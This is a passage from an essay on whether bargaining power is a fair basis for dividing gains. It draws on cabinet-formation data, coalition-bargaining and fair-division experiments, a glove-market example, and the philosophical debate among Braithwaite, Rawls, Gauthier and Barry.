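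| System | Observations | Correlation between ministries and seats | Formateur gets more than its seat share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary | 697 | 0.742 | 35.7% |
| Semi-presidential | 478 | 0.618 | 43.7% |
| Presidential | 376 | 0.598 | 82.4% |

Many earlier studies of Western Europe had found correlations of 0.90 or more. Even among parliamentary systems, the correlation is weaker outside Europe, and in some regions it isn't statistically significant. (A correlation shows how closely two quantities move together, so it could be high even if formateurs always took much more than their seats would justify. The last column is more informative about that.)

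The presidential figures seem to reflect bargaining power, though not the kind that an index measures. A president serves a fixed term that doesn't depend on parliament's support, so a president whose coalition partner walks out loses some votes for new laws, while a prime minister may lose office. The president therefore has a better disagreement point and a reason to offer partners less. Presidents' parties are also especially well represented in the most prestigious ministries (defence, foreign affairs, the interior and finance), so a count that treats every ministry alike understates their advantage.

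The study doesn't test this explanation against power indices or voting weights, and presidential systems differ from parliamentary ones in many other ways. For instance, presidents often appoint ministers who belong to no party. The study does establish that parties in some places don't divide by seats, so an explanation that relies on a universal sense of proportion can't be enough.

### Choosing partners before dividing

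Researchers can vary the rules of a bargaining game, though they can't assign constitutions or coalition partners at random. In *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022) did this with 432 students at the University of Valencia to test whether bargainers divide gains differently when they can choose their partners before discussing the shares.

The students negotiated in groups of five or seven over 100 points, which the experimenters later exchanged for cash. The groups of five had three parties, with 1, 2 and 2 members, and the groups of seven had four, with 1, 1, 2 and 3 members. Each member counted as one vote, and a majority could decide the division. In the smaller game, any two parties had a majority. In the larger one, the party of three could win with any other party, and the other three parties could win without it only by uniting, as in the five-party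 parliament.

One randomly chosen member negotiated for each party while the others watched, and the members then split their party's points equally. Earlier experiments had mostly given one person several votes, but here a large party could argue that it needed a larger share because more members would split it. The students played ten rounds, with new groups and parties each time.

Representatives could talk and propose divisions during the first minute, but they couldn't accept a division until it was over. Kamm and Siegenthaler varied whether representatives could also agree to form a coalition before settling the shares. Once a coalition formed this way, its members had to reach a deal with each other, and the parties left out could only watch.

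- Without commitment, representatives could form a coalition only by agreeing on a division.
- With late commitment, they could fix a coalition from the second minute on, when they could also accept divisions.
- With early commitment, they could fix a coalition from the start, before anyone could accept a division.

Kamm and Siegenthaler compared the results with two predictions. One divides the points by the number of members, as in Gamson's law, which gives everybody in the coalition the same pay. The other, based on pivotality, assigns each party the points it would get in a coalition, chosen so that they add up to 100 in every minimal winning coalition. In the smaller game, each party is assigned 50. In the larger one, the party of three is assigned 67 and each of the others 33, including the party with two members. The last column of the table shows proportional division with Shapley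 weights, which the experiment wasn't designed to test.

| Sizes of the parties in the coalition | By members | By pivotality | Proportional, Shapley weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 33, 67 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 2 and 2 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 1 and 3 | 25, 75 | 33, 67 | 25, 75 |
| 2 and 3 | 40, 60 | 33, 67 | 25, 75 |
| 1, 1 and 2 | 25, 25, 50 | 33 each | 33 each |

The pivotality column also shows the shares under the χ-value, so the experiment is a fair test of that rule. It is a poor test of proportional division by power, because when the three-member party governs with a one-member party, dividing by power and dividing by members both give a 75 to 25 split.

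#### The results

When students could commit early, they usually did, and then divided the points almost exactly in proportion to members. Otherwise, the result fell between the two predictions.

| | No commitment | Late commitment | Early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the coalition before the shares | not possible | 24% | 88% |
| Formed a minimal winning coalition | 73% | 77% | 91% |
| Median distance from division by members | 9.0 points | 8.1 points | 2.3 points |
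| Median distance from division by pivotality | 7.5 points | 6.6 points | 10.7 points |
| Weight on members, for proposers | 0.377 | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Weight on pivotality, for proposers | 0.541 | 0.513 | 0.187 |
| Weight on members, for acceptors | 0.277 | 0.248 | 0.690 |
| Weight on pivotality, for acceptors | 0.673 | 0.839 | 0.310 |

The weights come from regressions that explain each party's actual share by a mixture of the two predictions. For the parties that made the winning proposals, pivotality had a weight of 51 to 54 per cent when nobody could fix a coalition early, and 19 per cent when they could. The weights for the parties that accepted those proposals were higher but fell just as clearly. (They are regression coefficients, so the two weights need not add up to exactly 100 per cent.)

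The comparison between the three versions is the strongest part of the evidence, because Kamm and Siegenthaler changed only the timing of commitment. The evidence is weaker for the claim that pivotality dominates when bargainers can still leave. Without early commitment, the divisions were statistically about equally close to both predictions. In the larger game without any commitment, the median distance was 5 points from division by members and 7 from division by pivotality, so even there the students were slightly closer to Gamson's law. About a fifth of the negotiations without early commitment ended with some points for every party, which neither prediction allows.

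Small parties gave up bargaining power by committing early because waiting risked leaving them outside the coalition. In the smaller game, a party of one could hope for 50 points by waiting, but would get only about 33 by joining a party of two and dividing by members. With late commitment, small parties averaged about 33 points in the smaller game and 17 in the larger one, including the times they got nothing. Those that committed in the first minute, in the version that allowed it, did better than these averages by 7.6 points. Small parties that waited and got into the winning coalition did better still, by 12.5 points, but they couldn't know in advance that they would get in. The students learned to commit early with practice. In the first round with early commitment, only a third of the groups fixed a coalition before settling the shares, but from the seventh round on all of them did.

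Late commitment made little difference because representatives could disrupt it with a better offer. If two parties were about to fix a coalition, the third could propose a division that one of them could accept at once. During the first minute, the third party could only promise to propose one later.

Division by members also affects who governs together. Everyone in a coalition then wants the others to bring as few votes as possible, as long as the coalition still has a majority. Across all three versions, 88 per cent of the minimal winning coalitions were also the smallest possible ones. In the five-party parliament, dividing by seats would favour two governments with 140 seats each: the largest party with the 10-seat party, or the four smaller parties together. The 10-seat party could join either and get 1/14 of the ministries.

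#### From the laboratory to cabinets and gloves

Kamm and Siegenthaler point out that Warwick and Druckman's estimates for real governments are close to their own estimates for early commitment and very different from those for the other two versions. This would make sense if parties usually choose their partners before they divide the ministries. In Italy between 1948 and 1992, for instance, parties first formed a coalition to designate a prime minister, who then bargained with them over the list of ministers.

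The resemblance is suggestive, but the causes may differ, since Carroll and Cox's pacts and Cox's rebels would also make seats count for more than pivotality. The students' commitments were completely binding, whereas real parties often leave governments. The laboratory parties also differed only in size, while real ones disagree about policy, value different ministries and answer to voters. The experiment shows that the order of decisions can turn a division influenced by power into a division by seats. Testing whether this happens in cabinets would require evidence on when each government's parties committed to each other.

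Once the students had fixed a coalition, the parties had no outside options, since neither could leave and both would get nothing if the talks failed. The Nash bargaining solution and the Aumann-Drèze value both give each party half in that position, whatever the parties' sizes. But when a party of one joined a party of two, the split was close to 33 and 67, which gave each of the three people about the same pay. Kamm and Siegenthaler think the students divided by members because they cared about equality between people. The design made this easy, because everyone could see how many people were behind each vote.

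In the glove market, each glove has only one owner. If A and B behaved like the students who had committed early, they would split the money equally, since neither could turn to C any more. That is roughly their position after they have sold the pair and put the money in an account that neither can open alone. If they were still free to pair up with someone else, the results suggest that A's alternative would matter, though perhaps by less than the χ-value implies. This is an extrapolation from a voting game, and the alternative is of a different kind from the one in Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's 1989 experiment, where one bargainer could leave and collect a fixed sum.

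The experiment could help B predict an equal split after the sale, but not argue that A deserves no more than half. The small parties that committed early accepted less than pivotality would have given them because they feared getting nothing, and a person can accept a share for that reason without thinking it fair. Similarly, a party may take ministries in proportion to its seats to avoid another month of talks, without thinking that division fair. To find out what people consider fair, it would be better to ask those who have nothing to gain from the answer, though even they could be wrong.

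## Whether bargaining power is a fair basis for shares

Suppose a fire destroys C's glove the day before A and B make their deal. A now has nobody else to sell with, so A gets 1/2. If C's glove had survived, A would have got 4/5 under proportional division or 3/4 under the χ-value. With or without the fire, A and B bring the same two gloves and together earn 1. If A's larger share was fair because of something A had done, the fire should not have reduced it.

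Similarly, if there was no fire and a neighbour found a third left glove in a drawer, both rules would give B a smaller share, even though B might never have heard of the neighbour.

People generally accept this in prices. When a good harvest halves the price of wheat, a farmer is unlucky, but few would say the buyers treated him unfairly. High prices for scarce goods also encourage people to produce more of them. But a price can be useful without being deserved, and if A and B settle their shares privately after the sale, the split won't encourage anyone to make more right gloves.

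A might reply that the extra money compensates A for turning C down. But if A and C would have split their money equally, A gave up only 1/2, which A would also get from an equal split with B. A gave up 3/4 only if C would have settled for 1/4, and C would have done that only because A could have replaced C with B. So A can't use the deal with C to justify A's share without first explaining why C should have accepted so little.

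### The pianist and the trumpeter

Philosophers have argued about bargaining power and fairness since 1954, when Richard Braithwaite gave an inaugural lecture at Cambridge called *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), he was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem in ethics. He considered how two bachelors in adjoining flats should divide the evenings if one of them, Luke, plays the piano and the other, Matthew, plays the trumpet.

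Each man would most like to play alone, and his second choice is for the other to play alone. Luke prefers silence to both instruments at once, and Matthew prefers the reverse. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa later put these preferences on scales from 0 to 1.

| What happens | Value to Luke | Value to Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
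| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Matthew and Luke each measure gains on their own scale, so a gain of 0.1 may matter more to one than to the other. Suppes (1958), in a review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains that Braithwaite uses two strategies to find a common unit. A man's prudential strategy guarantees him as much as possible whatever his neighbour does, and his counter-prudential strategy limits his neighbour to as little as possible. Braithwaite assumed that each man would gain the same amount by switching from his prudential to his counter-prudential strategy while his neighbour remained prudent.

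With the figures in the table, Luke's prudential strategy is to play on a quarter of the evenings, chosen at random, which gives him 0.375. If he switched while Matthew stayed prudent, he would get 0.743, a gain of 0.368. If Matthew switched while Luke stayed prudent, Matthew's payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.507, a gain of 0.307. If these two gains count as equal, one of Matthew's units is worth 1.2 of Luke's.

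Braithwaite supposed that both men would play if they couldn't agree. The fair division, on his view, gives them equal gains over that noisy evening. If Luke plays alone on a fraction $t$ of the evenings and Matthew plays alone on the rest, their gains are equal when

$$\frac{1+t}{2} = 1.2 \times \frac{8-7t}{9}.$$

The solution is $t = 17/43$, so Luke gets 17 evenings out of every 43 and Matthew gets 26.

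Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less. This advantage depends entirely on the assumption that a failure to agree would lead to noise. If it led to silence instead, the same calculation with the same unit would give Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17.

The choice of bargaining rule matters too. Starting from the noise, the Nash bargaining solution gives Luke only one evening in 14. David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) derives a theory of morality from bargaining, preferred a rule that here gives each man the same fraction of the most he could hope to gain. Under that rule, Luke plays on 4 evenings out of 11. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* list these shares as 4/14 and 7/14, which can't be right because they don't add up to 1.)

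Suppes admired the lecture but wasn't convinced by the common unit. Braithwaite had defended it mainly with intricate arguments about the geometry of a parabola, and Suppes doubted that these would persuade either bachelor. A mediator who tells B that 1/4 follows from additivity may not persuade B either.

#### Rawls's objection

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls objects to the whole approach. He changes the instruments, so that Matthew plays jazz on the drums and doesn't care whether Luke is playing, while Luke plays violin sonatas. Braithwaite's reasoning would then imply that it is fair for Matthew to drum whenever he likes. Rawls concludes that the analysis lacks a morally acceptable starting point. The reversal from 17 evenings to 26 shows how much the division depends on the starting point.

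Rawls writes that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice." He thinks principles of justice must rank people's claims by relevant facts about them that don't depend on their social position or power to intimidate. Trial by combat ranks claims by who wins the fight, but people adopt principles of justice precisely to avoid settling disputes by force and cunning.

A could fairly reply that selling with C is an outside option, not a threat to harm anyone. Matthew's trumpet makes Luke's evening worse than if Matthew lived elsewhere, whereas A's selling with C leaves B no worse off than if A had never come to the market. So Rawls's complaint about intimidation applies much more clearly to Matthew than to A. His complaint about social position is harder for A to answer, because A's advantage is being on the scarce side of a market.

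Rawls was also writing about principles for a society's main institutions. His view allows A and B to haggle within fair institutions and keep whatever they agree on. His objection applies to anyone who defines a fair share as whatever haggling produces. A mediator who awards A 3/4 purely because the χ-value reflects A's power comes close to doing that.

### Mutual advantage and impartiality

The disagreement between Braithwaite and Rawls is part of a wider one about what justice is. In *Theories of Justice*, Brian Barry (1989) distinguishes two accounts. In one, justice consists of limits on self-interest that benefit everyone, while the other connects justice with impartiality.

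Gauthier's theory belongs to the first tradition. He asks what rules people with partly conflicting interests could each benefit from following, so it is natural to compare an agreement with what each person would have without it. Bargaining power therefore matters from the start. To remove bias, Rawls asks what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society or their natural talents.

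Mutual advantage does little to settle the dispute between A and B. Each gets nothing if they don't cooperate, so any division that gives both something is to their mutual advantage, even one that gives B a hundredth of the gains. Choosing among these divisions requires a theory of bargaining, and choosing a theory raises the same question about power. People whose cooperation nobody needs, such as the hat owner, also get nothing under mutual advantage.

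Impartiality seems to favour B. Suppose three people have to choose a rule before they know who will be A, B or C, and think each position equally likely. Each can expect 1/3 under any rule, because the market earns 1 in total. Counting A's alternatives only makes the shares more unequal, at 3/4, 1/4 and 0 instead of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so a cautious person would prefer the equal split between A and B.

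But the same cautious person would worry even more about being C, who gets nothing under either rule, and would prefer to give each person 1/3. Impartiality therefore also casts doubt on the assumption that a union should keep everything it earns. B can consistently appeal to impartiality only if B is also willing to share with C or can explain why C has no claim.

In *Don't Shoot The Trumpeter*, an earlier essay on the musicians, Barry (1979) objected that Braithwaite and his rivals all aimed to distribute utility, meaning how well each man's preferences are satisfied, when they should have aimed to distribute opportunity. If Luke and Matthew are dividing opportunities to play, it is much less obvious why Matthew's tolerance of noise should entitle him to nine extra evenings.

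A and B are dividing money, so their shares need not depend on how much each would enjoy it. Barry's distinction still suggests asking whether a difference in opportunity should lead to a difference in income. A had two possible partners and B had only one, so power-based shares give A more money. Someone who thinks people should have roughly equal opportunities may see B's lack of alternatives as a disadvantage to make up for, and object to a rule that gives B less because of it.

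### Advantages with an unjust history

Suppose the market has a fourth trader, D, who also owns a right glove. There are now two gloves of each kind, all four traders have a Shapley value of 1/2, and A and B would divide the price of a pair equally. If A burns D's glove, A and B are back in the original market, and A's share rises to 4/5 or 3/4. A rule based only on current alternatives gives A the same share as if D had never existed.

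The history of real bargaining advantages is often worse than this and harder to trace. Rawls argued in a later statement of his theory, quoted in Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. He mentioned political power, wealth and native endowments as sources.

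The best reply comes from Gauthier, who limited the starting points from which people may bargain. He adapted a condition from John Locke that forbids anyone to improve their own position by making others worse off than they would have been if that person had not been there. Gains from force and fraud therefore don't count when the bargaining starts. A division rule can include this limit without changing its formula. Putting D's glove back into the game before calculating anyone's power returns A's share to 1/2.

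This reply defends the fairness of power-based shares by explaining why some advantages count and others don't. Gauthier also had a more prudential argument for the limit, which is that people have little reason to keep an agreement that rests on coercion once the coercion has stopped. But to apply the reply, the mediator has to know that D's glove existed and who burned it, and needs similar knowledge about every other trader whose alternatives affect the result.

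Gauthier's condition also excludes less than Rawls wanted. If D's glove burned in an accident, A hasn't wronged anyone and can keep the advantage under this condition. Rawls would exclude accidental influences from the past as well, at least when people are choosing the principles for their main institutions. If A's grandfather burned the glove, A has inherited the benefit without making anyone worse off. The condition would miss this case if applied only to what A has done, although benefits inherited from someone else's wrongdoing are probably the most common kind of unjust advantage.

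### Merit and need

Even when nobody has done anything wrong, bargaining power may have little to do with merit. A might have found the right glove on a park bench, while B spent two evenings knitting the left one. Their Shapley values would be the same if A had knitted the right glove and B had found the left one.

A's best reply is that the value measures contribution. The market loses its whole gain of 1 if A leaves, because nobody can make a pair, but it loses nothing if B leaves, because C's glove is just as good. So considering the alternatives shows how much each trader adds to the market, which one can't see by looking at A and B alone. This is a plausible claim about fairness if people should be paid according to what they contribute.

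Rewarding contributions to the whole market doesn't lead to 3/4 or 4/5 for A, though. C contributes too, and the Shapley value gives A 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each. The rules that divide only the union's earnings credit A for having C as an alternative but give C nothing. It is odd for A to collect the reward for C's glove if the reason for counting that glove is that contributions deserve a reward.

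The reply also confuses what a person contributes with how easily that person can be replaced. A lifeguard who pulls a swimmer out of the sea deserves just as much credit even if a second lifeguard was standing on the beach. Likewise, C's spare glove does not reduce the credit B deserves.

The argument works better when an outside sponsor has a legitimate interest in the whole group, but A and B have no such sponsor. A regional government that funds joint projects, for example, can reasonably reward a firm for being a good partner to many other firms, because it wants more firms like that.

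Bargaining power doesn't match need either. Suppose B needs 1/3 for the week's rent. Proportional division gives B only 1/5, and the χ-value gives B only 1/4. A common reply is that society should provide for need separately, through taxes and benefits, and let bargaining power determine the shares. Under the χ-value, if A pays 1/12 in tax and B receives it, A keeps 2/3 and B has the 1/3 needed for rent.

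This is a reasonable division of labour, but it doesn't show that the original shares were fair. At most, it makes the system as a whole fair, and only if the benefit arrives. The reply also fails when the thing being divided is itself meant to meet people's needs. A health ministry that places clinics according to villages' bargaining power can't tell sick people in a weak village that someone else will meet their needs.

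### Power that feeds on itself

If people get more for having alternatives, they have a reason to create them, even at some cost. Under the χ-value, another spare left glove would raise A's share from 3/4 to 5/6, so A would pay up to 1/12 to have one made, even though it would go unused. Under proportional division, A would pay up to 1/10.

B has the opposite incentive. Without C's glove, B's share under the χ-value would rise from 1/4 to 1/2, so B could offer C up to 1/4 to burn it. C, who expects to get nothing, would probably accept. If A and B always divided the money equally, neither would have any reason to spend money on these schemes.

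The advantage can also grow over time. If the market opens every week and A keeps getting 3/4 of the proceeds, A will soon be able to buy C's glove. A then has a complete pair and no longer needs B, and B's left glove adds nothing to any group. Without the larger share, A would have taken longer to get there. Something similar may happen in politics if a party uses its ministries to win votes and then uses the votes to demand more ministries.

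The usual answer is that agreements which ignore power will not last. If A can do better elsewhere, A will go elsewhere, and B will be left with half of nothing. This is a prudential argument. It may give B an excellent reason to accept 1/4, but people can also have excellent reasons to pay a ransom, and that doesn't entitle the kidnapper to the money. (A, of course, is free to sell with C, so A's demand is far less objectionable than a kidnapper's. But what makes it less objectionable is A's right to leave, and the danger that A will use that right adds nothing to A's case.)

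The prudential argument also doesn't resolve the worry about accumulating power. As A gains power, ignoring A becomes more dangerous for B. This strengthens the prudential case for giving A a larger share, even though that result becomes more troubling as A's power grows.

The prediction that an agreement will collapse if it ignores bargaining power is also less reliable than it sounds. Many West European governments divide ministries roughly in proportion to each party's seats, and dividing them by power can itself lead the smaller parties to exclude the largest one. An agreement that ignores power is most likely to collapse when a strong member has a good offer elsewhere and is free to take it.

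Prudence can still matter morally. Someone who cares only about B might recommend a lasting split that gives A 3/4 and B 1/4 over an equal split that A will abandon next week. This gives B a reason to agree to the unequal split and a mediator a reason to propose it, but it gives A no reason to think that the extra quarter is deserved.

### What neutral people choose

In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, De Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked 286 people to divide money among three others. The people deciding received a fixed payment for each decision, so they had nothing to gain from favoring one division over another. The experiments took place at Brown University between 2013 and 2018.

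In the first version, three participants earned imaginary objects by answering trivia questions. Some objects were worth money only in combination, such as a left shoe and a right shoe, or a bicycle frame and two wheels. The dividers saw only how much each pair of participants could earn together and how much all three could earn, not the objects or the quiz. They then divided that last amount among the three. At the end, the experimenters picked one decision at random and paid the participants accordingly.

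The second version was the same except that the participants got their objects by chance instead of earning them. In the third, the dividers read about three imaginary musicians who could perform as a duo or a trio, and decided how the trio should split its fee. All the amounts in this version were ten times larger, and nobody received the money.

Every divider faced seven sets of figures, including the glove game with a total of $40. De Clippel and Rozen left out 12 dividers who chose unequal shares even when all three recipients were in identical positions. The table shows the average shares that the other dividers chose in the glove game, alongside three theoretical divisions.

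| | Recipient in A's position | In B's position | In C's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Objects earned in a quiz | 44% | 29% | 27% |
| Objects received by chance | 46% | 28% | 26% |
| Musicians | 54% | 22% | 23% |
| Shapley value | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Core | 100% | 0% | 0% |

So the dividers gave A's position more than an equal share, but less than its Shapley value and far less than the core would. The other sets of figures produced a similar pattern. On average, the shares were close to a mixture of the Shapley value and an equal split,

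$$\text{share}_i = \delta\,\varphi_i(v) + (1-\delta)\,\frac{v(N)}{n},$$

where $\delta$ is the weight on the Shapley value. De Clippel and Rozen estimated it at 0.37 in both versions with objects and 0.61 in the version with musicians. This single number accounted for about 98 per cent of the variation in the average shares.

The dividers disagreed with one another, which the averages don't show. In the glove game, 24 per cent of them split the money equally when the recipients had earned their objects, 38 per cent when chance had assigned the objects, and only 13 per cent did so for the musicians. Others chose the Shapley value or a division between that and an equal split.

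One set of figures included a null player, like the hat owner. Only 27 to 35 per cent of the dividers gave this player nothing, and the player's average share was between 16 and 22 per cent. The results for additivity were much better, with the average shares satisfying it in most of de Clippel and Rozen's tests. This is surprising because additivity had seemed the hardest of Shapley's conditions to defend as fair, while the null-player condition had seemed easy to defend. The mixture of the Shapley value and an equal split follows from these results, since any rule for three such players must combine the two if it always divides the whole total, treats interchangeable players alike and is additive.

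The dividers gave the Shapley value the same weight whether the recipients had earned their objects in a quiz or received them by chance. If they had seen a strong position as a sign of merit, the quiz should have made a difference. De Clippel and Rozen suggest another explanation, that the dividers couldn't tell how hard the quiz had been and so treated its results as luck too. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. But context clearly matters, since the story about musicians increased the weight on the Shapley value by about two-thirds.

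A follow-up casts doubt on how widely the mixture applies. In de Clippel and Rozen's games, nobody could earn anything alone. D'Eon and Larson (2020) varied what each player could earn alone in two online experiments, reported in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*. After removing careless answers, they had 75 dividers in one experiment and 74 in the other. Each divider read about three friends who earned gold in a video game, then split 60 pieces among them.

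In one of these games, the first player could earn 10 alone and the others nothing. The second player made up for this by being more useful in a pair with the third, so the first two had equal Shapley values of 25 and the third had 10. When the dividers didn't give everyone the same share, they mostly gave the first two players different shares and tended to favour the first over both of the others. Across the games, d'Eon and Larson found that people gave much more weight to what players could earn alone than the Shapley value does. The dividers also violated both additivity and the null-player condition.

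Neither experiment tested outside options within a formed union. All three recipients always cooperated and shared everything they had earned, so nobody was left out as C is. The pairs were alternatives to working as a trio, and the dividers in the glove game could and did give C a share directly. Testing the case of A and B would require an experiment in which two musicians have performed as a duo while the third stayed at home. The experimenters would vary what the first musician could have earned with the third, keep the duo's fee the same, and see whether neutral people changed the split.

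As a rough guess, if people gave the χ-value the same weight against an equal split as they gave the Shapley value, A would get about 59 per cent of the money in the versions with objects and 65 per cent in the version with musicians. Even these estimates may be too high, because D'Eon and Larson's dividers cared most about what people could earn alone, and A can't earn anything alone, despite the power that comes with having the only right glove.
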